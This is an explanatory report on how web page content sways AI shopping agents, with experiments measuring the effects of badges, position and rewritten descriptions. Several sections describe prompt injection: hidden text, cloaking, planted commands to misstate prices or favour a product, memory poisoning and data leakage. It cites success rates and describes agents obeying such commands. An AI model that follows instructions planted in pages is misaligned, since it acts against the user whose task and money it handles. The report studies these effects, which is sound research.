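# How web content influences AI agents, and how that differs from persuading people

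## How an AI agent reads a web page, and what counts as influencing it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that takes a series of actions towards a goal set by a person, called the user. A chatbot would describe some kettles, whereas an agent can open a shop's site, compare the kettles on sale, put one in the basket and pay for it. Along the way it reads pages written by other people, who often have a stake in what it does next, such as a seller who wants the sale or a fraudster who wants the user's card number. What they write can affect what the agent does for the user. Researchers have begun to run experiments to find out how strong this influence is and whether it resembles the influence of advertisements on human readers.

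The main products of late 2026 are built into browsers and apps that people already use. OpenAI closed its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 9 August and moved many of its features to a ChatGPT extension for Google Chrome. Since October, the extension's Work mode can control tabs, fill in forms and act on sites where the user is signed in (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*). Google has a similar function, "auto browse", for its Gemini assistant in Chrome (SMARTmania, *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči*, 2026). Anthropic offers paying subscribers a Claude extension that browses, clicks and fills in forms (Clubic, *ChatGPT s’installe un peu plus dans Google Chrome*). OpenAI also has personal agents for shopping, called dots, which have been able to pay through a ChatGPT Wallet since 13 November. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google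 pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that only a limited group of American subscribers has access and that they must confirm every purchase. Meta's rival agent, Muse, accounts for 70% of AI-agent traffic at retailers, according to a CNBC figure cited in Infobae's *Los asistentes de IA que pagan por el usuario* (2026). Retailers run agents too, such as Walmart's Sparky (The Business Times, *Who picked this gift?*, 2026).

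Most people still use AI shopping tools to search and compare, and do the buying themselves. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of American adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trust it to handle transactions. So for now, a page that sways an agent will more often change what it recommends than what it buys. Even so, in a Gartner survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 39% of senior marketing leaders said they had tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions made by machines and agents.

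### The loop

Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes an agent's working cycle in four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request with a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The program carries out that action in a browser, unless a safety check blocks it or requires the user's confirmation. The program then sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. According to *Atomicity for Agents*, a 2026 paper on security flaws in browser agents, the loop ends when the agent has completed the task, cannot make progress, or decides to stop.

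At each step, an agent's model works only from its context, the text and images it is given before it produces its next output. It does not interact with the browser directly. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, lists the contents of one such context: the task instruction, the page's address, the agent's previous action, an outline of the page's elements, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. The user wrote the task instruction, while the page's author wrote most of the content in the outline and screenshot. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) likewise describe agents in general as receiving input from users, web pages, connected services such as email, and tool outputs at different points in a single task.

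An agent reads and acts repeatedly, so a page that changes one click also changes which page the agent opens next and what enters its context after that. An early page can affect the final report even if the report never mentions that page.

### Why the agent's page is not the user's page

When an agent "reads" a web page, software converts the page's pixels, code or accessibility data into an "observation" and feeds that to the model, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists the main formats as screenshots, raw HTML (the code from which a browser builds the page) and the accessibility tree, a condensed outline that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids.

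These formats preserve different things. A screenshot keeps colour, size and how close elements are to each other, all of which a vision model can use. Kulikowski and More expect agents to treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link. Screenshots are also slow and take a lot of computation to process. HTML shows how elements nest, so an agent can tell that a Buy Now button inside one product's container belongs to that product. The accessibility tree reduces the page to roles, names and states, without the styling. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark, prints the same wiki home page in all three formats. A heading that is wrapped in several lines of tags in the HTML appears in the tree as a numbered entry with the word "heading", its title and the note "visible".

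Modern agents combine the formats, according to Kulikowski and More, but the agents in *LoWAgent* (2026) use a text-based browser that parses a page's code without rendering it, with screenshots added only for visual tasks. The statement "the agent saw the badge" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the format. An orange badge appears in a screenshot as an orange shape with words on it, while in an accessibility tree it is a few words, or an unnamed image if the designer made it as a picture without a description.

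An agent can receive text that a person visiting the same page never sees. For example, a page's style rules can hide a passage, shrink it to almost nothing or give it the colour of its background, but software that extracts text from the code without applying those rules will still pick it up. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this on his own system with a fake council page about bin collections. He planted six instructions in the page, five of them out of a human visitor's sight. Four reached the model as ordinary page text, including three that no visitor would have noticed. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image's description. A visitor would have seen that the subscription cost £52. The model received that price along with a request to tell the user that the subscription was free, but it ignored the request and reported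 the price correctly. This was one person's test of one home-built system, so it is good evidence only that the two versions of a page can differ.

Metadata is another cause, and usually an innocent one. Web authors write labels and descriptions for people who use screen readers, and agents now receive them too. Search Engine Journal's *How AI agents see your website and how to build for them* quotes OpenAI's advice, from the Atlas period, to give buttons, menus and forms descriptive labels so that ChatGPT can recognise what they do. Google's guide also covers WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets sites publish tools meant for agents. A sighted shopper would have no reason to look at these labels, descriptions or tools.

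A site can also send machines a different page from the one it sends people. *A Whole New World* (2025) defines this practice, cloaking, as serving different content according to the visitor's identity, and gives the old example of a server that recognises a search engine's crawler and sends it a page written to rank well. To do the same to an agent, the site must first recognise it as one, which can be difficult. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that many browsing agents run on Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, and identify themselves generically, as an ordinary browser would, and that some do not announce themselves at all. If the site does recognise the agent, a user who opens the same address to check what her agent read will see a different page.

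### Three routes of influence

Influence can be defined without any theory of what happens inside the model. Let P(a | r, x) be the probability that an agent with request r and page x takes action a, say buying a certain kettle. Change one feature of the page, which gives x′, and keep everything else as it was. The influence of that feature on that action is

P(a | r, x′) − P(a | r, x).

If an agent bought the kettle in 40 out of 100 runs without a badge and in 55 out of 100 with one, the estimated influence of the badge is 15 percentage points. Influence is measured as a change in probability because an agent may act differently each time it reads the same page. Jeong and colleagues stress that stable estimates often require many runs.

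The comparison between x and x′ is also necessary because agents make bad choices even when no page has swayed them, so a bad purchase alone isn't evidence of influence. Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair dryer, with 15 attempts each, and only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, Infobae reports. Many of the agents never asked obvious questions, such as whether the television was for video games.

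Page content can produce such a difference by three routes, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Information is a claim about the world, true or false, such as "the kettle holds 1.7 litres" or "delivery is free". When a true claim changes a choice, the page has served its purpose.

Presentation is how a page shows its offers, which can change without changing the facts about them. It includes which product comes first, which one has a badge, and whether a guarantee is worded in terms of the 98% of kettles that last five years or the 2% that don't.

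Instruction is text that the agent takes as a command. The agent can follow it without judging the kettle's merits.

Information and presentation can overlap. A "best seller" badge carries a little information because it makes a claim about sales, but it counts as presentation as long as the price and specifications don't change. Researchers often use the word "cue" for any feature of a page that can shift a choice, such as a badge, endorsement or claim, and they mean it to cover both information and presentation.

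It is harder to say what counts as an instruction. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as "press Next to continue", and an agent that ignored them all could not complete a form. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, typically one that displaces the user's task. The abstract of *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents* defines prompt injections as adversarial instructions that "persuade the agent to divert from its original task", which combines command and persuasion. The two can overlap, since an attacker can reinforce a command with an appeal to authority or urgency. Text that directs the agent to do something is best classed as an instruction, whatever rhetoric surrounds it. Jeong and colleagues draw a similar line when studying persuasion. They expose agents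 to arguments on matters such as online privacy and then set them an unrelated task, about which the arguments contain no directions.

A Google DeepMind paper on "AI agent traps", summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, instead sorts hostile content by what it attacks: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the dynamics among several agents, or the human supervisor. That classification suits an engineer deciding where to put a safeguard. The three routes are more useful for comparing agents with people, because an experimenter can show the same false claim, badge or command to both.

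### Persuasion, manipulation and nudges

Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2013) distinguishes manipulation from other ways of influencing behaviour, including coercion and rational persuasion. Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and letting them decide. Marketers and psychologists use "persuasion" more loosely, for almost any message that changes an attitude or a choice, and most research on models uses it this way too.

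Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. One standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the trickery account, fits web pages fairly well. In Robert Noggle's version, to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters little for the choice at hand, which is roughly what an irrelevant badge is meant to cause. The account does less well with nagging and peer pressure, which need not deceive anyone, so some philosophers also count certain kinds of pressure short of coercion as manipulation. For example, a shop's truthful "only two left" notice may hurry a customer without tricking her.

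A rival account defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. Invisible text on a web page is hidden from the user, but the model receives it in full, so anyone applying this account to agents has to decide whether the user's or the model's awareness counts.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing options or greatly changing incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for steering people towards better choices; the standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. Defenders of nudges argue that something has to be at eye level, so choosing what goes there can't be manipulative. The Stanford entry answers this well with the example of a packed subway car, where everyone bumps into everyone, but that doesn't entitle a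 passenger to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Likewise, some product must come first in a list of search results, but it is still fair to ask who put it there and why.

This vocabulary presupposes someone with beliefs, feelings and reasons. Whether a language model has any of these is disputed, and experiments with web pages will not settle it. Experimenters can record that an agent's choice changed when the page did. Jeong and colleagues, who measure persuasion as a shift in a model's stated position before and after an argument, write that their analysis "does not assume human-like belief formation". The model's own explanations do not solve the problem. Google's newer models return a short statement of intent with each action, but that statement is another output and may omit whatever decided the choice.

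"Persuade" and "manipulate" can still describe an agent's behaviour. "The badge persuaded the agent" means that the agent chose the item more often when it had the badge. "The page manipulated the agent" means that a feature of the page changed the agent's choices without giving a good reason for the change by the user's standards. The user's standards apply because the agent is spending the user's money.

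### One product page, two readers

In a hypothetical case, a user wants a quiet kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and costs under £50. A shop sells a 1.7-litre kettle for £46, but it is loud, at 78 decibels. The shopkeeper wants to sell it, either to the user in person or to her agent.

She could falsely claim that the kettle's noise level is 60 decibels. A person may believe her, or may scroll down and find a complaint about the noise in a review. The agent was asked for a "quiet" kettle, and because 60 decibels seems to meet that request, the number alone could lead it to rank hers first. But the agent can easily open five more pages about the same model, which few people would bother to do for a kettle. The lie misleads both readers in much the same way, and either could discover it by checking other sources.

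She could instead leave the facts unchanged, move the kettle to the top of the results page and give it an orange badge reading "Popular choice". The orange draws a person's eye, though they may have seen enough of these badges to discount them. An agent working from the accessibility tree receives the badge's text but not its color, while the kettle's place in the order is normally preserved in every format. Finding out how much either feature influences the agent, and whether it influences a person more, requires measurement.

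The seller could also add a hidden line asking AI assistants to recommend this kettle over all others. A human shopper would see no change. If the line were visible, she would find it odd and might trust the shop less. An agent that receives the line might ignore it, report it to the user as suspicious, or comply. If it complies, the page's decibel claims no longer affect the recommendation, whether they are true or false, and a user who asked for a quiet kettle gets this loud one because the agent followed the line instead of comparing noise levels.

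If the agent goes on to the checkout, the user may still have to approve the purchase. According to Medianews, a service such as ChatGPT Wallet has her review the product, the amount and the card before she confirms. She would see a kettle within her budget, charged to the right card, and would have no reason from those details to refuse.

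## Theories of why page text steers a model, and what they predict

Research on AI agents borrows heavily from psychologists' explanations of why badges and endorsements sway shoppers. For example, *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents* sorts instructions planted in web pages by the persuasion principles of the psychologist Robert Cialdini. But these theories are about people, and they apply to a language model only if it responds to page text for similar reasons.

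### What makes people persuadable

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced contradictory results. Attributing a message to an expert made it more convincing in some studies, made no difference in others, and sometimes backfired. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, tried to reconcile these results by arguing that persuasion can take two routes. A person on the central route thinks carefully about the merits of what is on offer, while a person on the peripheral route relies on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, without examining the arguments.

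Petty and Cacioppo call this careful thinking "elaboration". It requires motivation, which a buyer has if the purchase matters to her, and ability, which she may lack if she is distracted or knows nothing about the subject. As either one falls, she examines the arguments less closely and cues influence her more. The model also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour more reliably and hold up better against opposing arguments.

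A person can put in effort without taking the central route. Petty and Cacioppo describe a student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice exam and chooses by rules such as "'a' is seldom the correct answer". He may think hard about exams in general without thinking about the question. Likewise, an agent could write a long comparison of two kettles' badges and never consider how loud the kettles are, so a long chain of reasoning isn't proof of scrutiny.

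This is one of several dual-process theories, which distinguish quick judgements from deliberate ones. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue instead for a single route. If they are right, a badge and a decibel figure are both evidence, and a reader can weigh either one carefully or carelessly.

Cialdini (2001), in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion*, gives six principles for which cues persuade people. People say yes to those they like, repay favours, follow the lead of similar others, stick to their commitments, defer to experts, and want more of what is scarce. In one study he cites, door-to-door fundraisers showed residents a list of neighbours who had already donated, and residents were more likely to give when the list was longer. In another, wholesale beef buyers more than doubled their orders when they heard that foreign beef would probably run short. Their orders rose by 600% when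 they also heard that nobody else had this information. Cialdini was writing for managers and chose striking results, so his article is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they usually are.

Liking, reciprocity and consistency need some history between the two sides, and an agent opening a shop's page for the first time has none. Social proof, authority and scarcity each fit into a line of text, so they are easier to try on an agent, but they may work for different reasons. Cialdini argues that deferring to a well-chosen expert is an efficient shortcut to a good decision. He links scarcity to the fear of losing out, and cites a study in which more homeowners insulated their houses when told what they would lose by not doing so than when told what they would save. An agent with nothing to lose could still use the expert shortcut, even if scarcity had no effect on it.

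Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, add that people learn what marketers want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with sales attempts. Once a shopper recognises "only two left" as a tactic, she stops treating it as news about the stock and may think less of the seller. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of their paper, lists this as the "change-of-meaning principle". But she won't always recognise the tactic. According to the textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani reported in 2000 that whether a shopper infers a seller's motive depends on how easily that motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity she has to spare.

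By these theories, an agent should be hard to persuade. It doesn't get tired or bored, it can read every review, and its training text includes plenty of advice about sales tricks. There are four main explanations of why page text might sway it anyway.

### Four accounts of why models respond

One theory is that models learned human responses from human text. In the longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly written by people. In that text, products described as best sellers tend to get bought and praised. A model that predicts it well tends to respond the same way, whether or not it has anything like the feelings that lead people to do so.

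*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper on hostile web content by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, collects studies that fit this account. Models respond to framing, and an arbitrary first number skews their later judgements. When they retell a story, they are more likely to keep its negative and threatening parts than the rest, as people are. In one study, researchers phrased logically equivalent maths problems with "more", "less" or "equal", and the models' answers shifted in the direction of the word. The wording had no bearing on the right answer, which makes this result particularly hard to reconcile with the view that models use cues sensibly.

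But a model can make a human-like error for a different reason than people do. Models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long input, much as people best remember the start and end of a list, but this could come from how the software handles long inputs. People also write about distrusting advertisements, not only about obeying them, so a model that learned from their writing should have picked up some persuasion knowledge too. The account therefore needs to explain when a model will follow an advertisement and when it will distrust it.

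Another theory is that whoever writes a web page can give a model orders because the model doesn't perfectly separate the page's text from its instructions. The developer's rules, the user's request and the page's text all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Labels can mark where the page begins, but they are part of the same input, and the model has to learn to follow them. A model with perfect separation would obey "answer in French" when the user wrote it, but would treat the same words on a web page as part of the page's content.

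*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a measure of how well models tell instructions from data and applied it to nine models. None had a dedicated mechanism for this. Putting the instructions in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's rules, and the data in the user's message did not solve the problem. The researchers also tried better prompts, automatically optimised prompts and further training, but none produced a model that separated the two reliably and was still very useful.

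*ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture instead. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers the rest of the network uses. Normally a word has the same embedding whether it appears in a command or a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so a word in a document has a different embedding from the same word in a command. The modified models achieved better separation scores after ordinary instruction training, with no dedicated safety training. This supports the input account, since changing how the input is represented was enough to reduce the problem.

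This account explains why models obey planted commands better than any of the others do. But the missing boundary can't fully explain even that, because in Saxton's test with the fake council page the model received a hidden request to misstate a price and ignored it. The account also explains little about badges, since "best seller" isn't a command.

Perhaps, then, the agent is right to respond to the badge. A shop that awards best-seller badges on the basis of sales has told its customers something, and a buyer who can't test the kettle should use it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

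odds(suitable | badge) = odds(suitable) × P(badge | suitable) / P(badge | unsuitable).

If 30% of suitable kettles have the badge and 10% of unsuitable ones do, the badge triples the odds that a kettle is suitable, raising a 50% chance to 75%. If any seller can print a badge, suitable and unsuitable kettles are equally likely to have one, and the chance stays at 50%.

On this account, an agent should respond less to a badge when it already has the full specifications, and less still when the badge comes from the seller. If a researcher assigns badges at random, they carry no information about the products, but the agent isn't told this, so a shift towards the badged product doesn't by itself show poor reasoning. The same is true of a shift towards products listed first, because search engines usually put better matches first. But the account doesn't justify letting a badge outweigh a requirement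 the user stated. If the user asked for a quiet kettle and the page gives 78 decibels, the agent shouldn't choose that kettle because it sells well.

The last theory is that page text steers models because they are trained to be helpful. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Users who supply a document usually want the model to work from it, and an assistant that disputed every sentence would get poor ratings. Training therefore rewards the model for accepting what is in its context, and the model may also come to accept pages that no one vouched for. If so, it would be easiest to mislead when the page appears to help with the task. Franklin and colleagues cite tests in which attackers disguised malicious commands as guidance for the agent's task, and more than 80% of the attacks succeeded across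 five agents. They also cite evidence that models conform to a group of other agents, even when the group is fake and wrong.

The helpfulness training account has the least support of the four. Models could also conform because they imitate human text, and comply because of the missing boundary. To isolate the effect of helpfulness training, researchers would have to test the same model on the same pages before and after that training.

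More than one account may be true, and experiments can test them against each other. For example, a user could tell her agent that a shop assigns its badges at random. If a badge still makes the agent more likely to buy, the agent isn't using it sensibly as evidence, and imitation of human buyers becomes a more likely explanation.

### The *AI Agent Traps* taxonomy

The four accounts try to explain why page text steers a model, whereas Franklin and colleagues sort hostile content into six classes by its target. They define an "agent trap" as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that visits it.

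| Class | Target | How it works | A result the paper cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Puts commands where software reads them and people don't | Commands in page code changed 15–29% of summaries, depending on the model |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Uses loaded or authoritative wording, without an open command | Models judged identical texts differently when the named author changed |
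| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupts stored documents, memories or examples | One attack on agents' memories succeeded more than 80% of the time |
| Behavioural control | Action | Commands the agent to break rules, leak data or start other agents | Simple planted messages leaked personal data in about 20% of attempts |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sends signals that make many agents act together or set each other off | Fake agents pushed a group towards a wrong answer |
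| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Uses the agent's output to exploit the supervisor's habits | Summarising tools repeated ransomware commands as repair advice |

The paper acknowledges that its classes overlap. A hidden order to leak a password counts as both content injection, because of where it is placed, and behavioural control, because of the action it is meant to cause. Semantic manipulation covers most of what this report calls information and presentation, so it includes both ordinary marketing and efforts to fool the safety checks on a model's output. The taxonomy also includes slow effects that an experiment on a single page would miss. In "persona hyperstition", for example, people online describe a model as having a certain personality, the descriptions reach the model through search or retraining, and its behaviour comes to match them.

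*AI Agent Traps* is a taxonomy and reports no new experiments. The percentages it cites come from studies with different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the table can't be used to rank the classes by danger. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* mistakenly introduces "AI Agent Traps" as the name of a vulnerability. According to The Decoder, Franklin wrote on X that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". A proof of concept shows that an attack can work once, under conditions its designer chose. Franklin's paper is more cautious than his post. It describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical than the rest, calls one systemic attack "more hypothetical", and says that many categories have no standard benchmark.

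### Six predicted differences from human readers

Together, the accounts and the workings of agents suggest six ways in which influencing an agent should differ from persuading a person.

1. Agents read what people cannot see. This follows from the software that prepares pages for them and would hold under any of the four accounts. Hidden text can't influence a human visitor, so any effect it has on an agent is a difference between the two. Some researchers are also interested in "mecha-nudges", changes in presentation that steer machines and leave the page no worse for people. An agent that works only from screenshots should be safer, but not completely safe, because attackers can encode instructions in an image's pixels too faintly for a person to notice.

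2. Agents may take text as a command. A model with no firm boundary between instructions and data might carry out an order that a shopper would merely find odd. Franklin and colleagues report that pop-ups which people would easily ignore can divert agents from their tasks. The difference is probably one of degree, since people obey fraudulent emails too.

3. Copies of one model err alike. Suppose a misleading page sways some readers 10% of the time and others 70% of the time, in equal numbers. If 10,000 independent shoppers visit, it will sway about 4,000 of them. If 10,000 users all send the same model, it will sway either about 1,000 or about 7,000, depending on which kind of reader that model is. Franklin and colleagues expect correlated behaviour even between different models, because developers use similar training data and designs. Differences in users' requests should weaken the correlation.

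4. Sellers and attackers can rehearse their influence on the same model beforehand. Advertisers test their messages on people as well, but on a sample, and nobody can wipe a shopper's memory and try again. Anyone with access to an agent's model can show it a hundred drafts of a page and publish the one that worked best. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of a hundred will typically beat the average draft by about 12 points. An experiment that tests one ordinary badge would therefore understate what a determined seller could achieve.

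5. Susceptibility changes with model and version. Psychologists still cite persuasion experiments from the 1950s, but a result for one model may not hold for its successor. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), researchers gave agents a literature search that contained fake papers, some of which cited each other in loops. Claude-3.5 entered the trap in 23.8% of runs, GPT-4o in 93.0% and Qwen2.5 in 96.3%. Llama-3 looked safest at 5.6%, but it had used no tools at all in 43% of its runs and had only searched in another 49%. In the few runs where it used the tools properly, the trap caught it 67% of the time. On *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents*, planted instructions succeeded in 13% of tasks with GPT-5 and 43% with DeepSeek-R1. All of these are older models, so the spread between them is more informative than any one figure. If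 versions differ as much as models do, a page rehearsed on this month's version may fail on the next.

6. Cues that work through emotion, such as scarcity, work less on agents. An agent does not go without a kettle if the shop sells out. This is the least secure of the predictions, and the accounts disagree about it. If models learned human responses from human text, they may have learned to hurry as well. If they use cues as evidence, a low stock count could still matter, because it suggests demand and because the user really might miss out. Franklin and colleagues also cite a study in which shopping agents read traumatic, anxiety-inducing stories and then chose groceries on a budget. Their baskets became reliably less nutritious, with large effects across models and budgets. The stories came before the shopping and weren't about the products, so the study doesn't show how an agent would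 respond to an "only two left" notice. A direct test would put that notice in front of agents and people who were choosing between the same kettles.

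## Experiments that change one feature of a page at a time

On a real shopping site, a kettle with a best-seller badge usually differs from its rivals in other ways too. It may be cheaper, have better reviews or be at the top of the page, so an agent that buys it may have ignored the badge. Researchers therefore build a mock shop and assign the badge to products at random. Over hundreds of pages, kettles with and without the badge are then alike on average in price, quality, position and everything else, so if the agent picks those with the badge more often, the badge is the cause.

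One set of trials can measure several features if the researchers randomise each one independently. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a kettle gets a badge and another decides whether its price goes up by 10%. About half the badged kettles will cost more, and so will about half the others, so price can't explain a gap between the two groups. But the result is an average, so a badge that works only on cheap kettles would look like one that works moderately well on all of them.

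### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, applied this method to a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). The agent opens a results page with eight products in two rows of four, receives a screenshot, and puts one product in the basket. Its prompt asks it to use its best judgement for a typical person who has given no particular requirements. The products came from real Amazon listings, eight in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page by shuffling the products, changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigning three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop), and a notice that only a few items remained.

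They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fitted a conditional logit to each model's choices. This is a standard economic model of how someone picks one option from a fixed set. It gives every product a score,

V = position + tags + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + product constant,

where the product constant covers whatever else makes that product attractive, such as its brand. The probability that the agent picks product j is then

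P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_8)].

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the agent's actual choices most probable.

For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row adds 1.224 to its score, which multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by about 3.4 (e^1.224). If two identical kettles were in the same column, one in the top row and one in the bottom row, the agent would choose the top one in about 77 of every 100 cases where it chose one of the two (3.4 ÷ 4.4).

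All three models picked products in the top row more often, but the effect of the column differed between models. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no position effect would pick each of them 12.5% of the time. The fitted coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 11%. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often pick the product in the second column of the top row, at 27%, and least often the one in the bottom left corner, at about 3%. Compared with a place assigned at random, a seller who paid to appear in the top left corner would gain a great deal with GPT-4.1 and nothing with Claude Sonnet 4.

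The same arithmetic works for any change to a single listing. If the agent picks a product with probability p and a change adds b to its score, the new probability is

p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b).

For a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, the coefficients give these new shares:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
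| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add a low-stock notice | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The shop's endorsement had by far the strongest effect of the tags. The low-stock notice had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to choose the product. This fits the prediction that scarcity works less well on agents than on people.

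A "Sponsored" tag lowers a product's chances of being chosen only if the product stays in the same position, and sellers usually pay for sponsorship to get a better one. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row would far outweigh the tag's penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out. The move multiplies the odds by 1.41 and the tag by 0.77, so the odds rise by about 8% overall.

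Allouah and colleagues also express these effects as equivalent price changes. If a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its seller could roughly double the price and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still choose it as often, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash she could raise it by only 17%. An "Overall Pick" tag would offset a price increase of 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest of these figures are probably extrapolations, because the experiment kept its price changes modest to avoid turning the products into different offers.

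### Attempts to remove the position effect

Allouah and colleagues told an agent to ignore where products appeared on the page, but products at the top kept their advantage. When they also told the agent to put price first, it became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained. A stated preference can therefore weaken a badge's effect, even where an instruction to ignore position achieves little.

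The effect persists when agents don't see a picture of the page. In another version of the experiment, they received the products as a ranked list of text data without images, roughly as a shop would supply its catalogue to agents directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item on the list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The endorsement still made agents more likely to choose a product, and the sponsored tag still made them less likely to.

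The effect of a product's position changed with the model version, which no seller could have planned for. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the bottom row, while the official release favored those in the top row. The update also shifted a substantial share of purchases from some products to others, although the shop and its listings stayed the same. Different companies' models also made different choices, even when only the order of the products varied. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, against about 25% for the other two models, and some stapler brands were never bought. If most shoppers used the same model, its choices would largely determine which products sold.

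In a poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name three successors: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The poster describes the same general pattern, in which position effects differ between models, sponsorship makes a product less likely to be chosen, and the platform's endorsement makes it more likely. It gives no coefficients, so we can't tell from it whether the effects have shrunk.

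### Rewriting the description

The shop mostly controls a product's position and tags, but the seller writes its description. Allouah and colleagues tested what a seller could gain by rewriting it. This is a simple case of generative engine optimisation, which means changing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. They first ran 200 trials per category to find each product's share of sales. Then they chose one product at random from those that had sold, and gave a second model the product's features, a screenshot of the page and the competitors' sales shares. That model had to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the same sequence of shuffled pages, so only the description differed.

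The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The standard errors were around 1.3 points, so the gain with Claude Sonnet 4 is only just distinguishable from zero. Six of the 24 combinations of category and buying model showed significant gains, of between 9 and 24 points, and the other 18 showed no significant change. The largest gain was for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

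Each seller had only one attempt, so these averages probably understate what a seller could gain by testing different versions on the same model first. Competitors could do this too, but the experiment let only one seller rewrite at a time, so it didn't measure how their rewrites would affect her gains.

### What a cue is worth in money

Choice rates are a poor measure of strong cues because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose one cue adds 4 to a product's score and another adds 8. Against an otherwise identical product at the same price, the agent would choose the product with the first cue 98.2% of the time and the product with the second 99.97% of the time. In 144 trials, it would reject the first product two or three times and the second probably never, which is hardly enough to tell the cues apart. Price increases can show the difference more clearly. If each 1% increase lowers the score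 by 0.4, it takes a 10% increase to cancel the weaker cue and a 20% increase to cancel the stronger one.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, use this idea to measure cues in money. They show a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue when it costs g per cent more, then

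price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

It is the price premium that exactly offsets the cue. The product with the cue appears first in half of the trials, and each product in a pair carries the cue equally often. This keeps a preference for the first option or for one of the products from being mistaken for an effect of the cue.

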